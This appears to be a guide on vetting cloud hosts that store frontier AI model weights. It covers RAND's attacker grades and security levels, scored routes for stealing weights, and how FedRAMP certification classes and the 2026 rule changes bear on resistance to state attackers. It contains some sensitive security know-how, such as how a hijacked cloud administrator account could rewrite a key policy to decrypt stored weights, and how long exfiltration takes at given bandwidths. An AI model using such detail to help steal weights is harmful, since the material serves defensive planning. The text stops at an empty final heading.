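# Vetting cloud hosts of AI models: what compliance certifications show, and how to judge resistance to state attackers

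## Cloud hosts, model weights and three kinds of evidence about security

Vetting a cloud host means judging whether a company that rents out computers can keep a customer's AI model secret. Companies that train large AI models (developers) do much of their work on rented machines, so a finished model often sits on hardware, and in buildings, that the host controls. When a developer asks about security, the host usually answers with certifications, in which an outside firm or a public body vouches that the host meets a published standard. The best known are FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for vetting cloud services; SOC 2, a type of auditor's report; and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These certifications serve all kinds of customers, but a developer with a leading model also has to consider state attackers, meaning government hacking and espionage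 services and the groups that work for them. A host can hold all three certifications and still fail to stop such an attacker.

### Model weights

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller description of how to combine them, called its architecture. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, means putting a user's input through a long series of multiplications with the same weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive.

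*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why it focuses on protecting the weights. They embody all the computing, data and research that went into training, and a thief gets the benefit without paying for any of it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) with a trained model. These figures are dated, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to use one. At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would pay for about 15 trillion tokens of output. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because more employees have to know it and an engineer can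 memorise it.

The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force, pointed out in the talk *Security* that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training that the developer put in before release. The developer cannot take the copy back either. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

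Many parties want the capabilities of these models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned about six China-based AI firms. According to the agencies, the firms had extracted capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The result is an imitation, so a firm that wanted the original model would still need its weights.

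The size of a model's weights file gives defenders some help. RAND assumed that terabytes are easier to watch over than a short document, and expected models to grow. But size helps only if someone is monitoring outgoing traffic, because a connection of one gigabit per second can send out two terabytes in under five hours.

### Where the copies and keys sit

Developers end up with many copies of a model's weights. During training, the system saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. *AI Workloads*, a manual from the storage company MinIO, says checkpoints pile up faster than anything else a training job writes, and suggests deleting old ones automatically. A late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Google Cloud advises customers to keep one master copy of the finished model in its storage service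 and load it from there into the memory of the AI chips that run it. Developers make further copies for speed. NVIDIA's *Choose Kubernetes storage for model weights, compilation artifacts, and shared caches* recommends fast shared storage for large models that start on several machines at once. Backups add more copies. In May 2025, Thiergart said researchers still sometimes had weights on their own laptops, a practice she expected developers to cut back.

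Encryption protects the stored copies of the weights but does not, by itself, protect a running model, because the accelerator has to work with the unencrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. In an ordinary set-up, the weights are therefore readable in the machine's memory for as long as the model runs.

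The keys that decrypt the stored copies usually sit in a key management service. In a good one, the keys never leave the service. Programs send it decryption requests, and it checks each request against a policy that lists who may make them. This removes the danger of a mislaid key, but a thief who gains permission to use the key doesn't need to steal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Without breaking any cryptography, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the policy to grant access, and asks the service to decrypt.

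A developer can run its own key service elsewhere, which closes that route but requires much difficult engineering and adds an outside connection to secure. Or it can use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a region of memory so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the host starts a sealed virtual machine, the hardware produces signed proof of the software running inside, and a key-release service releases the key only if the proof is valid. The host cannot read the model, though it can still switch it off. The developer still has to trust that nobody has leaked the signing key built into the hardware or tampered with the sealed program while building it, neither of which it can easily see.

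### Tenants, the management plane and the host's staff

Cloud hosting is profitable because customers, called tenants, share hardware, and several may use one physical computer. Virtual machines use a layer of software to divide the computer into what look like separate ones, each with its own operating system. Containers are lighter packages that share one operating system, so a single fault in that system can expose all of them. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that platforms separating tenants by containers alone were much less secure than platforms that put each container inside a virtual machine. At several hosts, their test program broke out of its container, but a virtual machine still separated it from other tenants.

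Leading developers tend to avoid the problem by renting whole machines, known as bare metal. Tenants may still share the network, storage systems and monitoring dashboards, and a fault in any of these can become a cross-tenant flaw, which lets one tenant reach another's data or systems. Tampering may also persist when a machine passes from one tenant to the next. Some network cards contain their own small computer, which a tenant's changes can survive on if the host wipes only the server's disk.

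The management plane, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the control plane, consists of the host's systems for creating, configuring and repairing tenants' machines. An operator can use it to shut down a service, duplicate it or change its security policy. An intruder with the same powers may not need to break into the developer's machines.

The host's staff use these systems every day, so their access needs to be assessed separately. One provider confirmed to Nanos and colleagues that it held a single key that gave it full control, without a password, of every machine in the cluster they were testing. AWS, by contrast, designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, so that its operators cannot get in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can hardly verify such a promise, but that AWS had a third party examine this one.

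### Shared responsibility

A cloud host and its customer divide the work of security, an arrangement usually called shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine must update its operating system and configure its firewall, while AWS manages the building, the hardware and the software that divides each physical machine into virtual ones. With a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and access permissions.

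A host's certification therefore covers only the host's share of the security work. A developer that gives the wrong person permission to read a storage folder can have its weights stolen even if the host did everything right.

Some software is not clearly the host's or the customer's responsibility. Wiz (2021), a cloud security company, found serious flaws in OMI, a management program that Microsoft silently installed on customers' virtual machines when they switched on certain Azure services. Customers are usually responsible for updating the software on their own virtual machines, but many of them did not know that OMI was there. A significant number of systems stayed exposed even after Microsoft released a corrected version. A developer would do well to ask a host for a list of everything it installs on tenants' machines and who updates each item.

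### Kinds of host

The large general clouds sell a wide range of services, including storage and databases, and they added AI chips to an existing business. The three biggest, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all offer some form of confidential computing.

Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, defines them by their lack of traditional cloud services. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from neoclouds, and that the leading developers rent bare-metal servers and generally let the neocloud's operators view the developer's systems but not change them. Outside researchers have less reason to look for flaws in neoclouds than in the large clouds. Together was the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues knew to pay for reports of flaws.

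A developer gives up more control when a service such as Amazon Bedrock runs its models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* confirms that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there. This reassures Bedrock's customers, because the developer cannot see their conversations. But the developer also cannot protect its own weights there, so it depends entirely on what it can learn about the host.

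Some companies fit more than one of these categories. A growing number of neoclouds sell inference from the same machines that they rent out by the hour, so a model may run alongside a stranger's rented machine. Attackers already target the smaller services. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a breach at Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, among the events of a few weeks in November. A host that suits one model may also be unsuitable for another. In *OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may carry risks that rule out certain hosting environments, and promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model.

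### Documents, access and trials

A buyer can always ask a host for its own assurance that it is secure. *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014), guidance from CESG, then the British government's technical authority on information security, starts with such assurances, then covers contracts, independent reviews and independent tests. Evidence beyond the host's assurances comes as documents, access or trials.

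Documents, meaning certifications and the reports behind them, show whether an outside assessor confirmed that the host has the controls a standard requires. A control is a single measure or rule, such as requiring two people to approve an action. The confirmation applies only to the document's scope, which is the services, sites and period the assessor examined. CESG warned that some certificates require the auditor to verify only that a control, or a policy about it, exists.

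Access means audit rights, the contract clauses that let a customer or its agent inspect the host. A buyer uses them to check how the host actually runs the controls that protect the buyer's own weights. The wording matters because, in CESG's view, generic commitments add cost, have limited value and may be unenforceable.

Trials are attempts to break into a system. In a penetration test, testers try, by agreement, to break into a defined system and report the faults they find. A red-team exercise is a longer simulated attack with a goal such as copying the weights, usually carried out without warning the defenders. This category also includes flaws that outside researchers find on their own initiative. Buyers use trials to learn whether skilled people can defeat the controls in practice. A successful break-in shows that they could defeat the controls as they stood that day. A failed attempt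 is weaker evidence, because the testers had limited time and had to follow rules, and a state attacker has neither constraint.

### Certification, attestation and authorisation

In everyday use "certification" covers every official-looking document a host can produce, and the loose sense is often convenient. Strictly, a certification is a certification body's statement that an organisation meets a standard, as with ISO 27001. The organisation can choose the scope itself, and British government guidance, *Cloud security guidance standards and definitions*, cautions that an ISO 27001 certificate does not verify that the controls are effective. An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on claims that the host's management makes about its own controls. A SOC 2 report is an attestation. (Engineers use the same word for the signed proof that confidential-computing hardware produces, which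 has nothing to do with auditors.)

The customer decides whether to authorise a cloud service. Under the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Guidance on cloud security assessment and authorization* (2020), an organisation assesses the cloud service's controls and its own, then authorises the service and keeps monitoring it. US agencies use FedRAMP documents for such decisions. One customer's authorisation does not carry over to another. An agency that accepts a host for tax records has weighed the loss of those records, not the theft of a leading AI model.

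### The order of a vetting

Under the CESG guidance, as the legal news service Out-Law quoted it, the buyer first settles its own requirements, then finds out what the provider claims, judges how well those claims are supported, and finally considers the remaining risks. For model weights, the requirements depend largely on the attacker, so the developer begins by deciding whom the host must withstand. It can use RAND's five grades of attacker, which range from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. Next it reads the certifications, checks who the assessors were and what they examined, and compares the certified controls with what the chosen attacker can do. It then studies the host's record of breaches and of flaws that researchers have found. The developer should secure audit rights before signing, while it can still walk away, and the contract should also permit simulated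 attacks, since testers need the host's consent. Once it has the results, the developer decides which of its models, if any, to place with the host.

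## Deciding which attacker the host must withstand

A claim that a host is secure can be judged only if it specifies the attacker, the asset and the length of time. A data centre may keep out hobbyists indefinitely and a criminal group for a year, while a foreign intelligence service could break in within weeks. It may also protect stored files well but leave the memory of running machines poorly protected. If a developer asks only whether a host is secure, the host can answer by citing whatever its certifications cover.

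### Five grades of attacker

Most discussion of the subject borrows its attackers from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC).

| Grade | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
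| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

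The grades describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they keep OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Choosing between the two grades therefore means estimating how badly a state wants the model. A leading developer's newest model could plausibly be one of those targets, but an old model that is no better than free, downloadable ones almost certainly would not be.

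The budgets understate a state's resources because they cover one operation and leave out the tools, networks and access that the service built up beforehand. In RAND's example, an exploit that lets an attacker take over a Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a service that already has one can reuse it for very little.

OC3 covers both criminal groups and insiders because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. With a hosted model, the insider could work for the developer or the host, so a developer that chooses OC3 should say which insiders it means.

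RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. It warns that companies have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically. A developer that rents machines abroad should therefore also consider the local government a possible attacker.

### Five levels of defence

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system at that level can "likely thwart". An SL1 system stops amateurs, and an SL2 system stops most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard state operations, and SL5 the operations that states give top priority.

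Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND estimated are needed to reach it. The lists are cumulative. At SL2, an organisation keeps weights only on servers and puts all encryption keys in a key management service. SL3 adds software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and test attacks by an elite outside team. SL4 adds isolated storage, confidential computing where available, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

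An organisation can implement every measure listed for a security level and still lose to the attacker that level is meant to stop. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls them preliminary and says only that they "roughly achieve each level". When a host says it meets SL3, the buyer should ask whether it has worked through the list or has evidence that it can stop the attacker.

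### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND's team listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover, and estimated the chance that a single operation of a given grade would succeed with each. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives some of the scores most relevant to a host. A zero-day is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, and a side channel is an unintended leak, such as the radio signals a machine gives off.

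| Way of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment that the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
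| Reaching sensitive machines in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading a side channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 38 attack routes, 10 score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. Two routes score 5 for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. A host that has to withstand OC4 instead of OC3 must therefore close eight more routes, including the planting of agents among its staff, and must also defend the other 29 against an attacker who is better at most of them.

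RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of losing the weights. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the attack was meant to overcome. A well-defended host should therefore do better than the table suggests.

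On the other hand, RAND treated a route as infeasible for an attacker if it scored 1, which means a chance of success of up to 20%. That isn't small if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because defenders who notice one may block the next, and attackers learn from their failures.

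A developer also needs to adapt the list before using it to assess a host. The list has no separate entry for cross-tenant flaws, which would come under zero-days or faulty configuration. RAND describes attacks on one organisation, whereas a hosted model involves at least two, the developer and the host, each with its own staff to bribe and suppliers to compromise. The developer can mark each of the 38 routes as one for the host, the developer or both to defend against. For example, the host must defend against an armed break-in at the data centre, but both must guard against an agent applying for a job.

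### What the scores rest on

The scores are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six information security specialists in national security agencies. Experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and discussed their disagreements in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the routes. The published figures are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, not calculated averages. To check these opinions, RAND looked for real cases of every attack on the list and disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

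The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, eavesdropping and the recruitment of spies, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower grades. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers a leading developer most needs to stop, and for the routes the host has to defend, since it controls the building, the hardware and the technicians.

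RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would miss most of them.

The scores are also from 2024, and RAND defined its grades by headcount and money. AI has since increased what a small team can do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model. Getting into a company falls far short of copying its weights, but three people are far fewer than the ten in RAND's definition of OC3. A developer should not assume that an attacker with an OC2 budget can still do only what the OC2 scores indicate.

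A deeper objection is that any fixed list of measures distracts from an organisation's particular weaknesses. RAND agrees but argues that without a common scale, organisations reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires, which is a serious problem when the public also bears the risk. Both points seem right. The scheme is useful for naming an attacker and finding attack routes that a host has overlooked, but it is too rough to calculate the risk at any one host.

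### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that used RAND's levels to assess OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what defending against a state such as China would require. The Israeli news site ynet gives the same ratings and remark in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

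Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic's objection is partly fair. Outside reviewers cannot see a company's confidential controls, although they cannot see its hidden weaknesses either. But Anthropic had already said something similar about itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report the company published that month, says Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days, and added that no leading developer, itself included, could yet withstand them. RAND's OC3 includes insiders as well placed as a senior member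 of the research team, so protections that exclude sophisticated insiders probably fall somewhat short of SL3. Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, after its own AI Safety Levels, and a buyer could easily confuse that label with RAND's SL3.

Closing the gap would be expensive and could slow the companies' work on new models. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information.

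### What the ratings mean for a host

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) stresses that these ratings describe the laboratories and not their models. They also do not describe the companies that rent machines to the laboratories, and a host may be more or less secure than its customer. A buyer should ask each host whether anyone has assessed it against RAND's levels, for which services, and with how much access to its systems.

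RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design that comes closer to what a host would need. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. A buyer can use the design to see how far an ordinary cloud is from SL5, but it doesn't rate any existing host.

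The developer's and the host's security levels are still connected. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires supply chain security to match the organisation's own, and a host is one of a developer's most important suppliers, so a developer cannot reach SL3 with its weights on an SL2 host. One reason theft will become harder to prevent, according to Anthropic's August report, is that new computing capacity keeps coming from providers of uneven security maturity.

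A developer at SL3 has two reasons to ask a host for SL4, even though the developer would then be the easier target. Hosting arrangements can last for years, so a host at SL3 could become the weak point as the developer improves its own security. One host may also hold the weights of several developers, which makes it worth spending more to attack than any of them would be alone.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

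A level alone is too vague to test a host against, so the developer also has to specify the asset, the attacker, the route, the period and the probability of failure it will tolerate.

The asset should cover every usable copy of the weights, including checkpoints and backups. Other secrets need their own requirement. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal a developer's research ideas, and a person could give away some of those ideas in a short conversation.

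The model may need protection after the hosting contract ends. States collect encrypted data now in the hope of decrypting it later, a practice ynet describes in connection with recent AI discoveries about encryption. An encrypted backup stolen this year could therefore become readable while the model is still worth protecting.

A weak requirement might read:

> The host will protect the developer's weights against nation-state attackers with industry-leading measures equivalent to RAND SL4.

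No test could settle whether a host has met this. "Nation-state attackers" covers both OC4 and OC5, which differ a hundredfold in budget. "Equivalent" lets the host choose its own list of measures. The sentence gives no period and no routes, and it leaves open whether a small remaining chance of theft would count as failure. A better version would be:

> Any single OC4 operation will have at most a 5% chance of copying enough of model M's weights to run it. This limit applies from delivery of the weights until the host has shown that it has deleted every copy, including backups. The operation may start from an ordinary tenant's account, the stolen login of one host employee, or one corrupt technician in the data centre. The requirement excludes routes through the developer's staff and accounts.

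The 5% figure is an example, and the developer should account for repeated attacks when choosing its own. If each of four independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19%. A developer that expects four attempts and will accept only a 5% chance overall needs to limit the chance for each attempt to about 1.3%.

Nobody can measure such a figure directly. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 5%, testers would have to fail 59 independent times in a row. At OC4's full budget of $10 million each, that would cost $590 million. The developer can instead break the requirement into smaller claims that an affordable test could disprove:

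- Testers with an ordinary tenant's account and 60 working days cannot reach another tenant's storage or memory.
- Testers with one host employee's login cannot read the weights, change who may use the decryption key, or start a copy without a second person's approval.
- The machines that hold the weights cannot send out more than six megabits per second in total, so that two terabytes would take about a month to leave. (A thief who compressed the weights first would need less time.)

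If the testers succeed at any of these, an OC4 operation could almost certainly do the same, and the host has failed. If they don't, the 5% is still a judgement, but a better supported one. Testers can't be expected to find the zero-days that a state may already hold, so the developer can start the test by giving them the access that such a flaw would provide. This fits RAND's advice for SL3, which is that defenders should assume attackers already have access or abilities that nobody expected.

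## Reading a FedRAMP High certification

When a developer asks a host to withstand an OC4 operation, the host may reply that it holds FedRAMP High. High was FedRAMP's top grade until 2026, when the scheme renamed it Class D. A host has to do a great deal of work to get it. But the grade is based on how much harm a loss of data could do to a government agency, not on who might try to take the data.

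FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is part of the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government. It lets many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. By FedRAMP's definition, a certified service has completed a standardised assessment and review that agencies can rely on when deciding whether to use it. FedRAMP does not accept risk on an agency's behalf or sign a contract with the host. It can request corrective action or withdraw a certification, but says it has little other power.

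### How a host obtains the top grade

The host starts from a baseline of controls that FedRAMP draws from NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The current rules, which FedRAMP (2026) released in June, list 409 controls for the top grade, 322 for the next and 155 for the one below that, counting "enhancements", which are additions to a basic control. Older descriptions, such as the one from the assessment firm Schellman, give 410 for the top grade because they include CA-5, a since-removed control that required a plan for fixing open faults.

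Some of the 87 controls that only FedRAMP High requires directly address the theft of model weights. They include measures to stop data being smuggled out, isolate parts of a system from one another and detect tampering with equipment. Many of the 409 controls on the full list have little to do with theft. Thirty-five concern contingency planning, which keeps a service running after a disaster, and others cover emergency lighting, fire and water damage. The total number of controls is therefore a poor guide to how well a host resists spies.

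Two hosts can also implement the same control very differently. NIST leaves blanks in many controls, such as how often the host must repeat a check, and FedRAMP used to fill in most of them. *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs* (2026) announced that FedRAMP would remove the vast majority of these values and let hosts set and document their own. FedRAMP argued that hosts treated its minimums as targets, so if it required something every 30 days, they aimed for 30 days even when they could do it daily. That is plausible, but the change means that a buyer now learns less from knowing that a host has a control, and also needs to know the values the host chose.

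Under the traditional process, the host describes how it implements each control in a System Security Plan. A FedRAMP-recognised assessor tests the controls and writes a Security Assessment Report. The host then lists any unresolved faults in a Plan of Action and Milestones, with a date for fixing each one. The assessment must be no more than three months old when the host applies. If it is between three and nine months old, the assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed. The host remains responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including the parts others wrote.

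A host seeking the top grade also needs a federal agency to sponsor it. The agency reviews the service, authorises it for its own use and sends FedRAMP a signed letter. FedRAMP checks that the package is complete and issues the certification, after which the sponsor becomes an ordinary customer. The most thorough government review may therefore come from an agency concerned with its own data and its own use of the service.

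An assessor returns every year. Between visits, hosts have traditionally sent agencies monthly reports, based largely on automated scans for known software flaws, and an updated list of open faults. FedRAMP is replacing both with rules that require hosts to look for weaknesses continuously and deal with them according to risk. Elevate, a consultancy, says the rules become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026, and that FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any host that still does not comply after 7 March 2027.

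A list of Accepted Weaknesses replaces the Plan of Action and Milestones. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that hosts mostly used the old plans "to accept weakness for an extended period of time anyway". A buyer should therefore not assume that a host met the dates in an older plan, and may want to ask how long each weakness has been open and whether it affects the storage, keys or machines that would hold the weights.

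### What "High" measures

"High" comes from FIPS 199, a federal standard for sorting government information by the harm that its loss would cause. An agency considers three kinds of loss: someone reads the information (confidentiality), someone alters it (integrity), or the agency can't use it when needed (availability). It rates each as low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings:

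> overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A system that dispatches ambulances might hold few secrets, yet people could die if it stopped working. It would rate low or moderate for confidentiality but high for availability, which would make it High overall.

The formula doesn't account for who might attack. A medical database that interests only criminals and a defence database that several intelligence services want can both be rated High. The agency also considers only harm to its own work and to the people who depend on it, so the rating doesn't cover the theft of a developer's model.

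To help choose the controls for the current baselines, FedRAMP scored each one by how well it prevents, detects or responds to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, according to Schellman. This should make the list more useful against known techniques. Unlike RAND's grades, however, it doesn't specify the level of attacker money, patience or skill that a certified host must be able to withstand.

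### The Consolidated Rules of June 2026

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. They replace the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP certification", because too many people inside and outside government took the old term to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. They also replace the labels Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D. Agencies still rate their own systems low, moderate or high, so both sets of terms remain in use.

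| Class | Closest earlier label | Basis under the older Rev5 process | Uses for which FedRAMP presumes it adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | A recent outside assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, plus a short set of FedRAMP rules | Pilots, testing and work of very low risk |
| B | Low | 155 controls | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | 322 controls | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
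| D | High | 409 controls | Most systems at any impact level |

A host that calls itself "FedRAMP certified" without naming a class may hold only Class A, which can be based on a SOC 2 report the buyer has already seen.

A FedRAMP class shows how much assurance information the host has committed to supply, and how often. FedRAMP tells agencies that the classes are "not aligned to how secure a cloud service offering is". It adds that many services with excellent security pay only for Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

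For hosts on the Rev5 process, this somewhat understates the difference. A Class D host has to account for 254 more controls than a Class B host, and FedRAMP lets agencies use the classes as a quick gauge of how much a host has invested in security. But a buyer can't rank hosts by class, because a Class D host may still be easier to break into than a Class C host or an uncertified one, even though it has given the government more evidence about more controls.

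The documents have changed as well, and a buyer who asks for them by their old names may get an outdated set.

| Older document | Replacement | Use to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| System Security Plan | Certification Package Overview and Security Decision Record | The first describes the service and its scope; the second covers each control |
| Security Assessment Report | Security Decision Record, at least for individual controls | What the assessor found about a given control |
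| Plan of Action and Milestones | List of Accepted Weaknesses | Faults that the host has decided to live with |
| Monthly monitoring reports | Ongoing Certification Reports, among other material | Changes since the last assessment |
| Customer Responsibility Matrix | Secure Configuration Guide | Settings that the customer has to get right |

Hosts have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026, and FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* makes them mandatory from 1 January 2027. Hosts that are already certified have until their first independent assessment that starts after that date to comply with many of the rules. A preview of FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines* gave existing hosts until July 2027 to start using the new package overview, and until February 2028 to finish changing how they share their documents. Buyers will therefore see both old and new packages throughout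 2027.

### Why Class D stays on the older route

FedRAMP now issues two types of certification. Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, requires the host to account for each of its controls. The newer type, 20x, relies on Key Security Indicators, which summarise what the host's security can do. Examples include restricting network traffic, logging changes and replacing passwords with stronger ways to log in. The host has to support the indicators with data from its own systems. For Class C it needs at least two automated checks per indicator and six months of past results. The rules already set the Class D figures at four checks and 18 months.

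Automated checks can catch problems that arise between yearly assessments. If an engineer opens a firewall the day after the assessor leaves, an automated check can detect this within hours. However, the host writes the checks, so they catch only the failures the host thought to look for.

No company can yet obtain a 20x certification at Class D. FedRAMP is still working out the requirements for this class, which covers services whose failure could cause catastrophic harm, including deaths. In *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September 2026, FedRAMP expects the result to give more assurance than Rev5 Class D. FedRAMP had planned to open a pilot in December, but Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Update* (2026) reports that FedRAMP has postponed the pilot until January 2027 and that this phase of the work will last until at least June.

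Cloud hosts face a further obstacle in every class. FedRAMP designed the first phases of 20x for services that run on someone else's certified infrastructure, because most cloud services do, and gave low priority to the few companies that run their own. Those few include the large clouds and, under FedRAMP's proposed definition, companies that put their own machines in rented data centres, as many neoclouds do. FedRAMP plans to open 20x to companies that run their own infrastructure through its 2027 rules.

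Until then they depend on Rev5. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, although existing certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028. An applicant needs a complete package by the June deadline, normally including its sponsor's authorisation, according to FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027*. A neocloud that misses the deadline may have no way to reach Class D for some time. A buyer who finds no Class D certification at such a host in late 2027 should ask about timing before concluding that its security is weak.

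AI companies have started getting 20x certifications for their own products. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the search company Perplexity had received the first full certification at Class C. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot version at the same class, and Anthropic has begun the process. Each certification covers a product that agencies use and does not assess the host whose infrastructure the product runs on.

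### Reading a listing

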